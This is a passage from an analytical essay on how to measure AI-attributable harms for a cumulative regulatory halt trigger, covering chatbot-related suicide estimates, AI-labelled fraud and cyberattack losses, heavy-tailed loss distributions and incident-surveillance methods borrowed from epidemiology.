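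If chatbots raised the rate by 1%, they would cause 1,080 deaths a year, more than 20 times the 50-death threshold in California's law. A rise of just 0.05% would pass that threshold. Yet even a 1% rise would be very hard to find in national statistics. According to *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026), American suicide rates rose by 37% between 2000 and 2018, before ChatGPT existed. That averages about 1.8% a year, which is larger than the 1% effect.

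To detect an excess of 1,080 deaths in a count of 108,000, we would have to know the expected number of deaths to well within 1%, and nobody does. Random variation is a smaller problem. It is only about 330 deaths (the square root of 108,000), so the excess would stand out clearly if we knew exactly how many deaths to expect.

The example assumes that chatbot users die by suicide at the world average rate, which is probably wrong. *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* gives about 49,000 suicides in the United States in 2023, or nearly 15 per 100,000 people. At that rate, the baseline would be 180,000 deaths and a 1% rise would add 1,800. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026) cites a World Health Organization estimate that 73% of suicides occur in low- and middle-income countries. Those countries have more than 73% of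 the world's population, so the suicide rate is higher in rich countries, where chatbot use is probably more common. But users may be at lower risk for other reasons. The 1% rise is also only an illustration, and no study supports it over a 0.1% rise or a 1% fall.

A net fall in suicides is a real possibility. Suppose that chatbots cause 1,080 deaths and prevent 2,160. National statistics could at best show the net change of 1,080 fewer deaths. Lawsuits and news reports would show some of the deaths caused but few of those prevented, because people who decide not to kill themselves seldom appear in either. A trigger based on harmful cases could therefore halt a technology that saves lives on balance, while the 1,080 deaths would not set off a trigger based on the net change, because other people benefited. We don't normally excuse a manufacturer for a dangerous defect because its product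 does good elsewhere, particularly if it could fix the defect and keep the benefit. This favours counting harmful cases when deciding whether to change a product. The net effect seems more relevant to a halt, which might also remove or delay the benefits.

### Why users can't simply be compared with non-users

A higher suicide rate among people who use chatbots than among people who don't wouldn't by itself show that chatbots cause suicide, because people in distress may seek out chatbots. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024) raises this problem about earlier research on Replika, a companion app. Poor mental health may lead people to the app, or a third factor, such as a bereavement, may lead to both. There is some direct evidence for the first possibility. In a large longitudinal study cited by the review of adolescent mental health, depression and anxiety predicted later dependence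 on AI.

This kind of confounding can easily be much larger than the effect itself. Suppose people in severe distress die by suicide at a rate of 60 per 100,000 a year and everyone else at a rate of 5. If 10% of chatbot users are in severe distress but only 5% of non-users are, the overall rates will be 10.5 for users and 7.75 for non-users. The users' rate is 35% higher, even though chatbots have no effect in this example. A researcher looking for a 1% effect would have to remove almost all of that difference by adjusting for distress, but surveys and medical records measure distress only roughly.

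The bias can also hide real harm, for example if chatbot users are at lower risk because they are more often employed or have more friends than non-users. A raw difference between the two groups is therefore weak evidence of either the size or the direction of chatbots' effect.

### Comparing people with themselves

One way around this problem is to follow the same people over time, which removes the effect of lasting differences between users and non-users. In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used public Reddit posts to do this. They identified 3,451 people who wrote about "my Replika" or "my Rep" and collected their posts from the year before and the year after they first wrote in a Replika forum. They then matched these users with similar people who used other chatbots, voice assistants or no AI at all, and compared the changes. If suicidal language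 rose by three points among Replika users and by one point in the matched group, the estimated effect would be two points. This comparison, known as difference-in-differences, also removes the effect of trends that affect everyone.

Replika users came to express more loneliness, depression and suicidal thinking than the comparison groups. They also wrote more about grief and about other people, and in interviews some users described emotional support and practice for social situations. This is stronger evidence than a simple comparison of users and non-users, but other events in users' lives around the time they turned to Replika could still explain the changes. Someone who downloads a companion app after a divorce might well have become lonelier anyway. Users may also have started using Replika months before their first post. The study measured language, which is only loosely connected with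 self-harm.

*Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, another companion service, through surveys. Sustained companionship predicted lower well-being a year later, apparently because users spent less time with other people. But of the 1,182 people in the first survey, only 439 answered the second. If users who were doing well lost interest in both the app and the survey, the remaining sample would look worse off than users as a whole.

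### When a companion disappears

A better comparison is possible when a company changes or withdraws a chatbot for everyone at once, because the users don't choose the date. Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Disrupted Companionship*, collected 30 such events between February 2023 and May 2026. They include OpenAI's removal of its model GPT-4o in August 2025 and Character.AI's decision that autumn to bar under-18s from open-ended chat. For 19 of the events there were enough Reddit posts to analyse. The core of their model, somewhat simplified, is

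yₜ = α + βt + λxₜ + Dₜ(θ + ψt),

where yₜ is the share of posts on day t that express, say, suicidal thoughts. The terms α and β describe the level and trend before the event, and xₜ is the same measure in unrelated forums, to allow for changes in the wider world. Dₜ is 0 before the event and 1 from the day it happens, so θ is the sudden jump and ψ is any later change in the trend.

Anxiety, stress and suicidal expression all jumped when the disruption began. Suicidal expression jumped more when users lost a feature their relationship depended on. This could mean that companions had been protecting people, but it is equally consistent with people having become dependent on their companions and being hurt by the loss. The study measures the effect of taking a companion away from someone who already has one, not the effect of never having had one.

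The estimated jump may also be too large. Unless users had lost access completely, Do and colleagues included an event only if a negative reaction was documented, which made them more likely to find distress. Upset people may post more than usual, so the share of unhappy posts can rise without anyone's mood changing. The software that classified the posts was about 90% accurate in earlier tests, but it was trained on ordinary mental-health forums and might mistake grief over a lost chatbot for suicidal thinking.

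Hospital data would avoid most of these problems. Character.AI's age limit allows a natural comparison, because it applied to 17-year-olds but not to 18-year-olds. If open-ended chat had been causing self-harm, emergency visits for self-harm should have fallen among 17-year-olds relative to 18-year-olds after November 2025. The difference would probably be small, since most teenagers never used Character.AI heavily and some will have moved to another chatbot. Finding no difference would therefore not prove much, but a clear fall would be hard to explain in any other way.

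### Dose and response

If chatbots cause harm, people who use them more should, other things being equal, suffer more of it. In a joint trial, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology randomly assigned participants to a text chatbot or one of two voice versions, and to personal or other kinds of conversation. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) sets out the research questions, and *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) describes the measures of loneliness and dependence. According to a summary by Do and colleagues, heavier users ended up lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable.

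However, the researchers randomised the type of chatbot and let people choose how long to talk, and a lonely person may talk for longer. A dose-response pattern is convincing only when something other than the user's state determines the dose. Developers could arrange that quite easily. For example, OpenAI has added reminders to take a break during long sessions. If it first introduced such a reminder for a random half of its users, and those users then spent less time chatting, any later difference in signs of crisis between the halves would be due to the reminder.

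Model updates offer another source of variation. OpenAI estimates that its October 2025 update reduced undesired replies in conversations about suicide and self-harm by 65%. If such replies had been causing a substantial amount of self-harm, it should have fallen more among ChatGPT users than among users of chatbots that didn't change. Testing this would require linking OpenAI's records of who used which model and when to hospital and coroners' records of who came to harm, with adequate protection for privacy. No developer appears to have published such a study.

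## How much of the loss from fraud and cyberattacks is due to AI?

Fraud and hacking should be easier to assess than self-harm, because the damage is mostly money and governments already add it up. Victims reported $20.9 billion in internet-crime losses to the FBI for 2025, and the FBI labelled about 4% of that as AI-related. But the FBI applies the label when a complaint mentions AI, whether or not AI caused the loss. The share of fraud that would disappear without AI could be well above 4% or close to zero. There are hardly any labelled losses for hacking. Hacking totals also differ from fraud totals because a single theft can exceed all other hacking losses that year.

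### What the official figures count

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) summarises about a million complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). It gives figures for "AI Related" complaints for the first time, listing 22,364 complaints with losses of $893 million.

| Type of crime | All reported losses | Labelled AI-related | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8,649 million | $632 million | 7.3% |
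| Business email compromise | $3,047 million | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Fake technical support | $2,135 million | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and confidence fraud | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Government impersonation | $798 million | $7 million | 0.9% |
| Ransomware | $32 million | $0 | 0% |
| All complaints | $20,877 million | $893 million | 4.3% |

(In business email compromise, a criminal poses as an executive or supplier to redirect a company's payment. Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays.)

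A complaint gets the label if it "contains a reference to artificial intelligence". IC3 analysts review some complaints, but they mostly have to rely on what the victim noticed. A victim who never suspected that a chatbot wrote the messages will not mention one, so that complaint will not be labeled.

The label can also include cases in which AI was not used to commit the fraud. Someone who put savings into a fake "AI trading" fund would presumably be counted, even if a person wrote the whole sales pitch. AI-related cases account for 38% of losses in the copyright and counterfeiting category, a far larger share than in any other category, but they come from only 63 complaints. Some of those complaints may be about AI products that copied the victims' work, which is not fraud committed with AI.

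Voice cloning accounts for little of the loss labelled as AI-related, despite its publicity. Victims reported losing a little over $5 million to "distress" scams, in which the caller pretends to be a relative in trouble and may use a clone of that relative's voice. Investment fraud makes up $632 million, or 71%, of the AI-related total. The FBI notes that all investment fraud exceeded $8 billion and takes this as a sign that many victims don't realise how far AI is involved. That may be true, but the gap between the two figures would be the same if AI had played no part in the rest.

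The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, counts fraud losses separately from the FBI. According to the FTC, consumers reported losing about $16 billion to fraud in 2025, roughly 25% more than in 2024. Its database collects reports from nearly 180 sources, including other government agencies, so adding its total to the FBI's could count some losses twice.

In Britain, the City of London Police count reports in which victims identified AI as a factor. These rose from 193 in 2024–25 to 956 in 2025–26, and the losses rose from £1.2 million to £9.6 million. The later figure is still small compared with the £879.8 million that victims reported losing to investment fraud alone, according to the City of London Police's *UK victims lost £2.4 million a day to investment fraud in 2025*. Part of the rise may come from greater awareness, since people who have read about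 voice cloning are more likely to suspect it. A new national reporting service also opened in December 2025, partway through the second period, which could have changed what victims were asked or chose to say.

British banks don't record whether a fraud involved AI. The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the industry's trade body, sorts scams in which customers send the money themselves into eight types, none of which refers to AI. A bank sees the payment but usually not the conversation that led to it. Banks also find it increasingly hard to tell whether these scams start online, by phone or in some other way. Cases of unknown origin accounted for 4% of the money lost in 2022 and 24% in 2025. A bank that doesn't know how a scammer reached its customer has little chance of knowing whether AI wrote the script.

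Even counts of the same crime differ widely. The banks put losses to investment scams in 2025 at £221.5 million, a quarter of the police figure. The bank figure covers payments that UK Finance members confirmed as fraud, while the police figure adds up what victims said they lost. A trigger would have to name one of these sources in advance, because a limit of £500 million, for example, is well above the bank figure but well below the police figure.

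### Correcting for losses nobody reports

Most fraud victims never file a report. According to *Five Fraud Stats From 2025*, law-enforcement agencies believe that only 2% to 6.7% do, and the FTC estimates that Americans lost $196 billion in a year when they reported losing $12.5 billion. The Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) uses FBI data to estimate losses of $148 billion for 2025. It also puts losses from AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion.

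The federation's $6.3 billion figure appears to be the FBI's $893 million multiplied by a constant, rather than an independent estimate. The federation's overall total is 7.1 times the FBI's, and 7.1 times $893 million is $6.3 billion. The calculation therefore assumes that victims of AI scams report their losses as often as other victims do and always notice the AI. The federation also describes the $6.3 billion as an addition to its total, although in the FBI's data the total already includes the complaints labeled as involving AI.

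If a cumulative trigger were set at $1 billion in AI-related losses a year, the same amount as in California's SB 53, the reported figure for 2025 would fall just short. Whoever chose the correction for under-reporting would in effect decide whether the halt happened, because any correction above 12% would take the figure over the limit, and existing corrections are 600% or more.

### Fraud was growing before chatbots

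Losses reported to the FBI were already rising before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late November 2022, from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $6.9 billion in 2021 and $10.3 billion in 2022. They then rose to $12.5 billion in 2023, $16.6 billion in 2024 and $20.9 billion in 2025. Growth after the release was slower in percentage terms, at about 27% a year instead of 57%, but slightly faster in dollars.

To estimate how much of the 2025 total is due to AI, we have to subtract the losses we assume would have occurred without it. Three simple assumptions about how fraud would have developed give very different answers.

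| Assumption about losses after 2022 without AI | Baseline for 2025 | Implied effect of AI |
|---|---|---|
| They stay at the 2022 level | $10.3 billion | $10.6 billion more |
| They rise by as many dollars a year as in 2020–2022 | $19.5 billion | $1.4 billion more |
| They rise by the same percentage a year as in 2020–2022 | $39.6 billion | $18.7 billion less |

None of these baselines is very credible. The pandemic moved much of daily life online in 2020 and 2021, so those years are a poor guide to normal growth, and AI is unlikely to explain every departure from a trend. Still, a developer facing a halt would argue for the last row, its critics would argue for the first, and both could cite official data.

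Several other things changed over the same years. Scammers moved to social media, where reported losses have grown to eight times their 2020 level, according to the FTC's *Reported losses to scams on social media eight times higher* (2026). Criminal enterprises in Southeast Asia built compounds where trafficked people are forced to run investment scams. An FTC official in The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says* attributes part of the latest rise to a sharp increase in reported losses of $100,000 or more. Cryptocurrency made it easier to move money abroad, and it is involved in 54% of the losses reported to the FBI, compared with 4% for AI.

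These causes overlap. Of the $893 million in AI-related losses, $659 million also involved cryptocurrency. If a scammer found a victim on social media, won her trust with the help of a chatbot and collected her savings in bitcoin, removing any one of the three might have prevented the loss, so the whole loss can fairly be attributed to each. The shares of losses due to each cause will therefore add up to more than 100%, and a figure for losses due to AI doesn't imply that other causes account for only the rest.

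The British figures give more reason to doubt that AI alone drives the trend. Criminals who target British bank customers have access to the same models, yet these customers' losses were £1.20 billion in 2020, peaked at £1.31 billion in 2021 and were £1.28 billion in 2025. Losses rose 4% from 2024 to 2025, while the FBI's total rose 26%. Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most victims of such scams, which gives them a strong reason to block suspicious payments. The comparison is rough because the two sources cover different crimes, but it suggests that defences and liability rules can matter at least as much as scammers' capabilities.

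### New fraud, cheaper fraud or the same fraud

Suppose that scammers took $100 million in one year without AI and $110 million the next, and that AI played some part in $60 million of the second year's losses. Labeling every case perfectly would identify the $60 million in which AI was involved, but the loss AI caused could be almost anything from zero to $60 million.

The loss due to AI would be zero if scammers had only swapped their old scripts and translators for a chatbot and would have taken just as much without it. The extra $10 million would then have some other cause. The loss due to AI might be $10 million if AI made each attempt cheaper or more convincing, so that the same gangs robbed a few more people. It would be $60 million if no scammer could have reached any of those victims before. In that case, fraud without AI must have fallen by half for unrelated reasons, which is unlikely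 but not impossible.

Records of attempted scams would help show how AI affects fraud losses. If AI makes scams cheaper to run, scammers should make more attempts, with about the same success rate. If it makes scammers more persuasive, the success rate should rise. If it only replaces older tools, neither the number of attempts nor the success rate should change much.

Fraud statistics give conflicting evidence about AI's effect. In the United States, the number of fraud reports was stable in 2024, but the FTC found that the share of people reporting a fraud who had lost money rose from 27% to 38%. More persuasive scams could explain that rise, but so could fewer reports from people who lost nothing. In Britain, a foreword to UK Finance's report by two of its sponsors, BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin, describes a 62% jump in scam attempts at nine financial institutions in 2025, while confirmed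 fraud cases across the industry rose by only 11%. This looks more like a growth in easily made attempts that mostly fail. Both sponsors sell fraud-detection technology, and the foreword gives no loss figures to support its forecast that autonomous AI agents will be criminals' "next force multiplier".

Another approach is to compare kinds of fraud that AI should affect to different degrees. A cloned voice ought to be most useful for impersonating a chief executive, a bank or the police. According to UK Finance, losses to fake chief executives fell to £5.6 million in 2025, the lowest since 2021, and losses to fake bank staff and police officers fell to £55.5 million, the lowest since 2020. Telephone-banking fraud, where a cloned voice might defeat a bank's voice recognition, fell by 53% to the lowest level on record. Fewer people now bank by telephone, but UK Finance also credits the recognition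 software. Losses to investment scams rose by 40% and losses to romance scams by 23%. Both rely on long written conversations, which chatbots can produce in large quantities.

This pattern could arise without any AI, so it doesn't establish that chatbots contribute to fraud and voice clones so far do not. Banks now check whether the name on an account matches the person the customer means to pay, which catches someone posing as a solicitor but not a fake investment adviser whom the customer trusts. Investment scams also take a long time to come to light. UK Finance records a loss when a bank confirms the fraud, sometimes years after the first payment, so part of the 2025 rise comes from payments made in earlier years.

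Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High in 2026* reports that filings for false identities in a national fraud database fell by 35% in the first half of 2026. In the same period, Cifas, the non-profit that runs the database, warned of growing concern about AI-assisted impersonation and doctored documents. The concern may be overstated, or forgeries may have become good enough to escape detection. Counts of detected cases can't show which explanation is right, but banks could find out by testing how many known forgeries pass their own checks.

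Surveys avoid the problem of who chooses to report. The ONS, Britain's statistics office, interviews a sample of households in England and Wales about crimes they have experienced, whether or not they went to the police. It estimates that there were 4.5 million incidents of fraud in the year to June 2026, 11% more than in the year before. An earlier edition recorded a 31% rise, to 4.2 million incidents, in the year to March 2025. Of those, 3 million involved a loss, and victims got all of it back in 2.1 million cases. The survey would be a better source than complaints for a cumulative trigger, because a publicity campaign can't inflate its figures. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that raw counts of AI incidents mix up risk with the amount of use and people's readiness to report. However, adding a question about AI to the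 survey would again measure only what victims had noticed.

The most direct way to find out how many cases involve AI would be to investigate a random sample thoroughly. With 1,000 complaints, investigators who could obtain the scammers' messages, accounts and seized devices could estimate the share to within about three percentage points. Their findings would replace victims' guesses, but would not show what the scammers would have done without AI. Comparing countries with different languages is a promising way to study that. A gang that could write convincing English but not Finnish gains much more from a chatbot in Finland than in Ireland. If losses since 2022 had risen much faster in countries whose languages few foreigners can write, that would be good evidence that AI had brought scammers new victims.

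### Money lost in intrusions

The FBI classes data breaches, ransomware, malware, hijacked phone numbers and botnets (networks of infected computers) as cyber threats. Reported losses in these five categories were $518 million in 2025, of which $6.3 million, or 1.2%, was AI-related. Sixteen ransomware complaints mentioned AI, with no reported losses.

That zero is almost uninformative. The FBI's ransomware figure normally leaves out lost business, wages, files and equipment, as well as the cost of hiring specialists to repair the damage, and for many firms these will be most of the loss. Some victims don't state a loss, and the total excludes reports made directly to FBI field offices. The figure averages about $9,000 per complaint, which seems too low to explain why ransomware worries people, and the bureau calls it artificially low.

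Hacking victims are also less likely than fraud victims to know whether AI was involved. A fraud victim saw the messages, but a company that finds its files locked sees the result of an intrusion, and malicious code written by a model may look much like code written by a person. The model's developer may be able to find a customer who used its service to write an attack, but it will often not learn which company the customer then broke into or what that company lost. If the criminals run a downloaded model on their own computers, no developer can see how they use it.

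Insurers' files would give a better measure of the amounts lost, since a policy that covers business interruption pays for the lost trade that the FBI leaves out. But the files would not cover uninsured firms, and a claims handler has no particular reason to establish whether the intruder used an AI model. To get a total for AI-assisted intrusions, someone would have to match developers' records of misuse with insurers' records of loss. Until then, no one can tell from the official figures how much money AI-assisted hackers have taken.

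Tests of hacking ability measure what a model can do to a target that the testers have prepared, so they don't help us estimate losses. To cause a loss, a criminal also has to get access to the model, find a victim with weak defences and something worth stealing, and get away with the money. Defenders are using better tools too. The espionage campaign that used Anthropic's coding tool, one of the ten incidents in the escalation test described earlier, was a serious demonstration of capability, but it adds nothing to a total of money lost because stolen secrets have no market price.

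British card and account fraud is a small example of attempts rising while losses fall. According to UK Finance, the value that criminals tried to steal without the customer's involvement, including the fraud that banks stopped, rose by about 6% in 2025, while the amount they took fell by 5%. Hacking of private individuals has also become less common over the longer run. The ONS estimates that there were 817,000 incidents of computer misuse in England and Wales in the year to June 2026, 23% more than a year earlier but 54% below the 2017 level. The survey doesn't cover businesses, where the largest losses occur.

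This evidence gives little reassurance about the most recent models, because loss figures come out late. The FBI published its 2025 figures on April 6, 2026, so a theft in January 2025 took 15 months to enter a public total.

### When one theft outweighs the rest

Even with perfect data on AI's role, the way cyber losses vary in size would complicate adding them up, a problem that hardly arises with small frauds.

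A common model for very unequal losses is the Pareto distribution. If m is the smallest possible loss, the chance that a loss exceeds some larger amount x is

(m/x)^a,

where a, the tail index, determines how quickly large losses become rare. When a is 3, losses above $10 million are a thousand times less common than losses above $1 million. When a is 1.1, they are only about 13 times less common.

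From this we can work out how much of the total the largest losses hold. The largest fraction p of losses are those above the level t = m × p^(−1/a). As long as a is greater than 1, the average of all losses above t is t × a/(a−1), and the average of all losses is m × a/(a−1). The largest fraction therefore holds

p × t/m = p^(1−1/a)

of the total. For the top 1% of losses, this is about 5% when a is 3 and about 66% when a is 1.1. If a is 1 or less, the theoretical average is infinite, and no amount of past data gives a stable figure for a normal year.

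Suppose there are 1,000 intrusions a year with an average loss of $1 million, and a trigger halts development if the annual total passes $2 billion. When a is 3, the total will stay within a few per cent of $1 billion almost every year. A single intrusion large enough to set off the trigger on its own would occur about once in 27 million years. Only intrusions becoming much more frequent or much more costly in general would set it off, which is the kind of change a cumulative trigger is meant to detect.

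When a is 1.1, an intrusion of that size occurs about once in 60 years, and most of the years that pass the limit do so because of one such loss, so the trigger is in practice a single-event rule. It also detects gradual change poorly. In most years the total falls well below its long-run average, because that average is pulled up by giant losses that rarely occur. For the same reason, the top 1% would hold less than half of the total in most individual years, and far more in a few. If a new model led to 20% more intrusions, the increase would be obvious in the first case, but in the second it would be about the size of the ordinary year-to-year variation.

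The FBI doesn't publish individual losses, so we can't properly estimate the tail index for cyberattacks from its report, but the report does contain a strong hint. One announcement it lists for 2025 attributes a $1.5 billion theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit to North Korea. Whether or not the thieves used AI, the theft was nearly three times the year's reported losses in all five cyber-threat categories combined. Those categories had about 10,000 complaints, with an average loss of $51,000. Even if the world had a hundred times as many intrusions, a tail index of 3 would imply a $1.5 billion loss only about once in 80 million years. An index of 1.1 would imply one roughly every year, so the real index is clearly much closer to 1.1.

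The yearly totals also vary widely, as a low index would predict. Americans aged 60 and over reported ransomware losses of $636,000 in 2023, $43,000 in 2024 and $5.6 million in 2025, although the number of complaints only doubled over that time. Some of this variation may be due to victims who gave no figure. Romance-fraud losses in the same age group rose steeply but less erratically, from $357 million to $389 million and then $584 million.

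Fraud losses are also very unequal. In UK Finance's data, scams in which customers sent the money themselves, excluding those over goods that never arrived, made up 1.8% of all fraud cases but 36% of the money lost. A Pareto distribution would need an index of about 1.3 or lower to match that. The fraud total stays steady because there are four million cases a year and nobody can lose more than they own or can borrow. A £1 million loss would add less than 0.1% to the national total. An exchange, a bank or a hospital group can lose far more, so the Pareto pattern holds up to much larger losses.

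A regulator could avoid this problem by counting intrusions instead of dollars, or by capping the amount that any one loss adds to the total. Either change would make a general rise visible again. But the trigger would then treat a theft like the one from Bybit as one case among thousands, so it would need a separate rule.

The calculations above also assume that losses occur independently. If many criminals use the same model to exploit the same flaw in a widely used program, thousands of firms could suffer modest losses within a week. The total would jump, but a single-event rule would miss it unless the rule defined when related losses count as one event, as insurers already have to do in their contracts. The value of a cumulative trigger also depends largely on whom AI helps. It will add little to a single-event rule with a sensible limit if AI mainly enables skilled groups to rob larger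 targets. But if AI mainly enables unskilled criminals to attack small firms, as in the earlier example of the 25,000 break-ins, cyber losses will resemble fraud losses, and only a total will show how large they are.

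## What statistical evidence would a cumulative trigger need?

Nobody can halt anything on the strength of a total without first deciding what to count and how large a total would be normal. Epidemiologists who watch for outbreaks, and regulators who watch for side effects of vaccines, already face this problem. A cumulative trigger for AI would need the same four things that they use:

- a case definition, which specifies exactly which events count;
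- a measure of exposure, so that nobody mistakes growth in use for growth in danger;
- a baseline, the number of cases to expect without the AI system;
- a stopping rule, which specifies how much evidence is enough for an alarm when officials look at the figures every month.

If all four requirements are met, officials who expect ten cases of some harm a month could detect a doubling by the second month. A 10% rise would take about eight years to detect, and a baseline set 10% too low would produce the same alarm even if AI had no effect. Statisticians have good stopping rules, but the other three requirements depend on data that hardly anyone collects for AI.

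### Deciding what counts as a case

Mengesha and colleagues describe four problems with raw counts of AI incidents. Analysts count different things under the same name. The counts don't distinguish a more dangerous system from a more widely used one. Missing data can look like an absence of harm, and the totals depend heavily on who reports incidents. To address the first problem, they write a four-part question before counting: who or what is at risk, what exposes them, which event counts as harm, and over what period. Their question about harmful chatbot conversations, mentioned earlier, covers only American users who seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and counts conversations by calendar year.

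Without this discipline, a count can rise tenfold for reasons that have little to do with harm. An incident database run by the OECD had 8 entries that matched the chatbot question in 2024 and 77 in 2025. Removing duplicates and articles about general trends left one case in 2024 and three in 2025. Duplicates arise partly because the database's software groups articles within a four-day window, so it can record an old death as a new event when later articles cover a lawsuit. A trigger set at a fivefold rise in entries would have gone off on the basis of four cases in two years.

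People also disagree about cases even when they share a written definition. In a small check, Mengesha and colleagues had three raters classify incidents involving injuries from self-driving cars and four raters classify chatbot incidents. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. The average kappa between pairs of raters was 0.56 for the cars and 0.68 for the chatbots. Some of this disagreement will cancel out in a large total, but when the total is near the limit, a few disputed cases could decide whether a halt begins.

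### What goes wrong without exposure

Self-driving cars are the only kind of AI with good counts of both harm and use. The American road-safety regulator requires companies to report certain crashes, and Mengesha and colleagues count 537 such reports in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. A trigger based on the total would register almost a doubling. But Mengesha and colleagues also estimate that the cars drove about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, so reported crashes per mile fell by about 42%.

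The mileage figures are rough because they come partly from a trade association and partly from one company's announcements. But if the 2024 estimate is right, the crash rate fell as long as the cars drove more than about 108 million miles in 2025. The total number of crashes still matters to anyone who wants fewer crashes now, though some of these crashes will have replaced crashes by human drivers. The falling rate is a better guide to the next generation of cars, and it suggests they will be safer.

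Incident reports aren't mandatory for most kinds of AI, so a trigger would probably have to rely on news coverage. California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report every collision within ten days and their mileage every year. To test how well news coverage works as a substitute, Abraham and colleagues compared these collisions, month by month, with self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database, which depends mostly on the press. The comparison covers 85 months by the paper's count, although the dates it gives, January 2019 to February 2025, span only 74.

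The two series had a correlation of 0.123, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Allowing for news to appear two months late raised this to 0.199, which could still be chance. Abraham and colleagues also used the same rules to sort each month of each series into a phase of risk, from no recorded cases to rapid growth. The two series fell into the same phase in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance, which gives a kappa of 0.062 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The news-based phase is therefore almost useless as a guide to the official one.

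Different case definitions explain part of the mismatch, since the news-based series includes some incidents outside California and some involving Tesla cars with a human driver in charge. A trigger for chatbots or fraud would have the same difficulty, but without an official series to reveal it.

California's mileage data can also be used to convert the news-based count into a rate. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the database recorded 39 incidents while the cars drove 23.4 million miles in the state, or 1.67 incidents per million miles. The monthly count was nearly flat over that time. The rate per mile declined, but the decline could be due to chance.

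Only developers have records of chatbot use comparable to mileage records for cars. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that Americans had about 4 million conversations with chatbots about suicide or self-harm in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. They estimate that the chatbot responded badly in 2.4 million of these conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. By these estimates, the number of bad responses rose by two-thirds, while their share fell from 60% to a third. They classify this trend as "mitigating", meaning that use is growing while harm per use falls. Their simulation, which uses rough margins of error, gives a 59% probability to that label, 10% to "escalating" and the rest to no clear answer.

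This is weaker evidence of improvement than it appears. The exposure estimate applies OpenAI's figure of 0.15% of weekly users to every chatbot in both years, and the harm estimate multiplies that exposure by the failure rate in OpenAI's own tests. The fall in harm per conversation therefore reflects only the improvement in those test results, and OpenAI had picked the test conversations because they were difficult. An official using these numbers for a trigger would in effect be relying on the developer's evaluation of its own product.

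Exposure is even harder to measure for fraud and hacking, because criminals do not report their attempts. Mengesha and colleagues tried to classify AI-enabled attacks on large financial firms with data from Verizon, an American telecoms company that compiles reports of breaches. Confirmed breaches at large financial firms fell from 117 to 50 between two successive years, while breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. They think the fall mostly reflects noise and changes in which organisations supplied data, and they decline to name a trend for either these attacks or deepfake investment scams. They treat "unclassifiable" as a legitimate finding, so anyone who writes a cumulative trigger has to decide what happens when the data are inconclusive. If the default is to let AI development continue, developers have a reason not to collect the data.

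### Deepfakes and the six phases

Abraham and colleagues describe six phases that a kind of harm can be in. They borrow these phases from public health, where governments had to act during the COVID-19 pandemic on case counts they knew were incomplete.

| Phase | What it means |
|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | Nobody has recorded a case, which may only mean that nobody looked |
| Rare occurrence | Scattered cases, at a very low rate for the amount of use |
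| Rapid expansion, unmitigated | Incident rates grow faster than use, without effective controls |
| Endemic, unmitigated | The rate is stable and high, and safeguards have made little difference |
| Endemic, mitigated | Cases continue, at a lower rate and with less severe harm |
| Rare, mitigated | Cases are few and mild, because controls work |

A harm can also return to an earlier phase, for example when a safeguard stops working. Each phase is meant to prompt a different response, from watching for early signs to mandatory reports and audits.

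They applied the scheme to 296 deepfake incidents recorded between March 2017 and September 2025. Nobody knows how many people make deepfakes, so as a stand-in for exposure they used the "stars" that users of GitHub, a code-sharing site, had given to eight deepfake programs. Each star lost half its weight every 24 months. They calculated how many incidents to expect each month from the stars, the volume of Google searches for "deepfake" and the passage of time, then looked for lasting changes in the gap between actual and expected incidents. The gap widened in March 2022 and stayed raised for the remaining 43 months, averaging 0.43 standard deviations above its long-run mean. The raw count did not surge until 2023.

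An adjusted series might therefore give a year's more warning than a raw one. But GitHub stars are a poor measure of use, because they reflect programmers' interest in a tool, and someone who makes a fake video with a commercial app may never visit GitHub. When Abraham and colleagues divided the same series more finely, the months from February to September 2025 averaged 13.2 incidents each, the highest level in the data. Relative to the number of stars, which had multiplied, this was close to normal. The researchers leave open whether the risk had subsided or the number of stars had just grown faster than the risk. A halt trigger based on the incident count would have gone off in those months, while one based on incidents per star would not.

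Other choices also affect the results, and a developer facing a halt would contest every one of them. The model includes a curve for time, which absorbs part of any steady rise in harm. Repeating the analysis with different half-lives for the stars put the main break in September 2021 or February 2022. The broad pattern of a quiet period followed by a raised one held in every check, but a trigger needs more than that. Under the six-phase rules, the period since March 2022 counts as "endemic, mitigated", but the paper's main analysis classes it as "unmitigated" because no outside measure had been shown to reduce deepfake risk at a structural level. With the self-driving data, moving one threshold to half a standard deviation reclassified 26 of the 128 months in the full series.

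For these reasons, Abraham and colleagues want a panel of experts to declare the phase, using the statistics as one input. Experts know things that the series leaves out. When they read the reports on self-driving cars, they set aside the Tesla incidents and traced the main turning points to three events: Waymo's first recorded incident in California in 2016, the arrival of its rival Cruise in 2022, and Cruise's withdrawal after an accident in October 2023.

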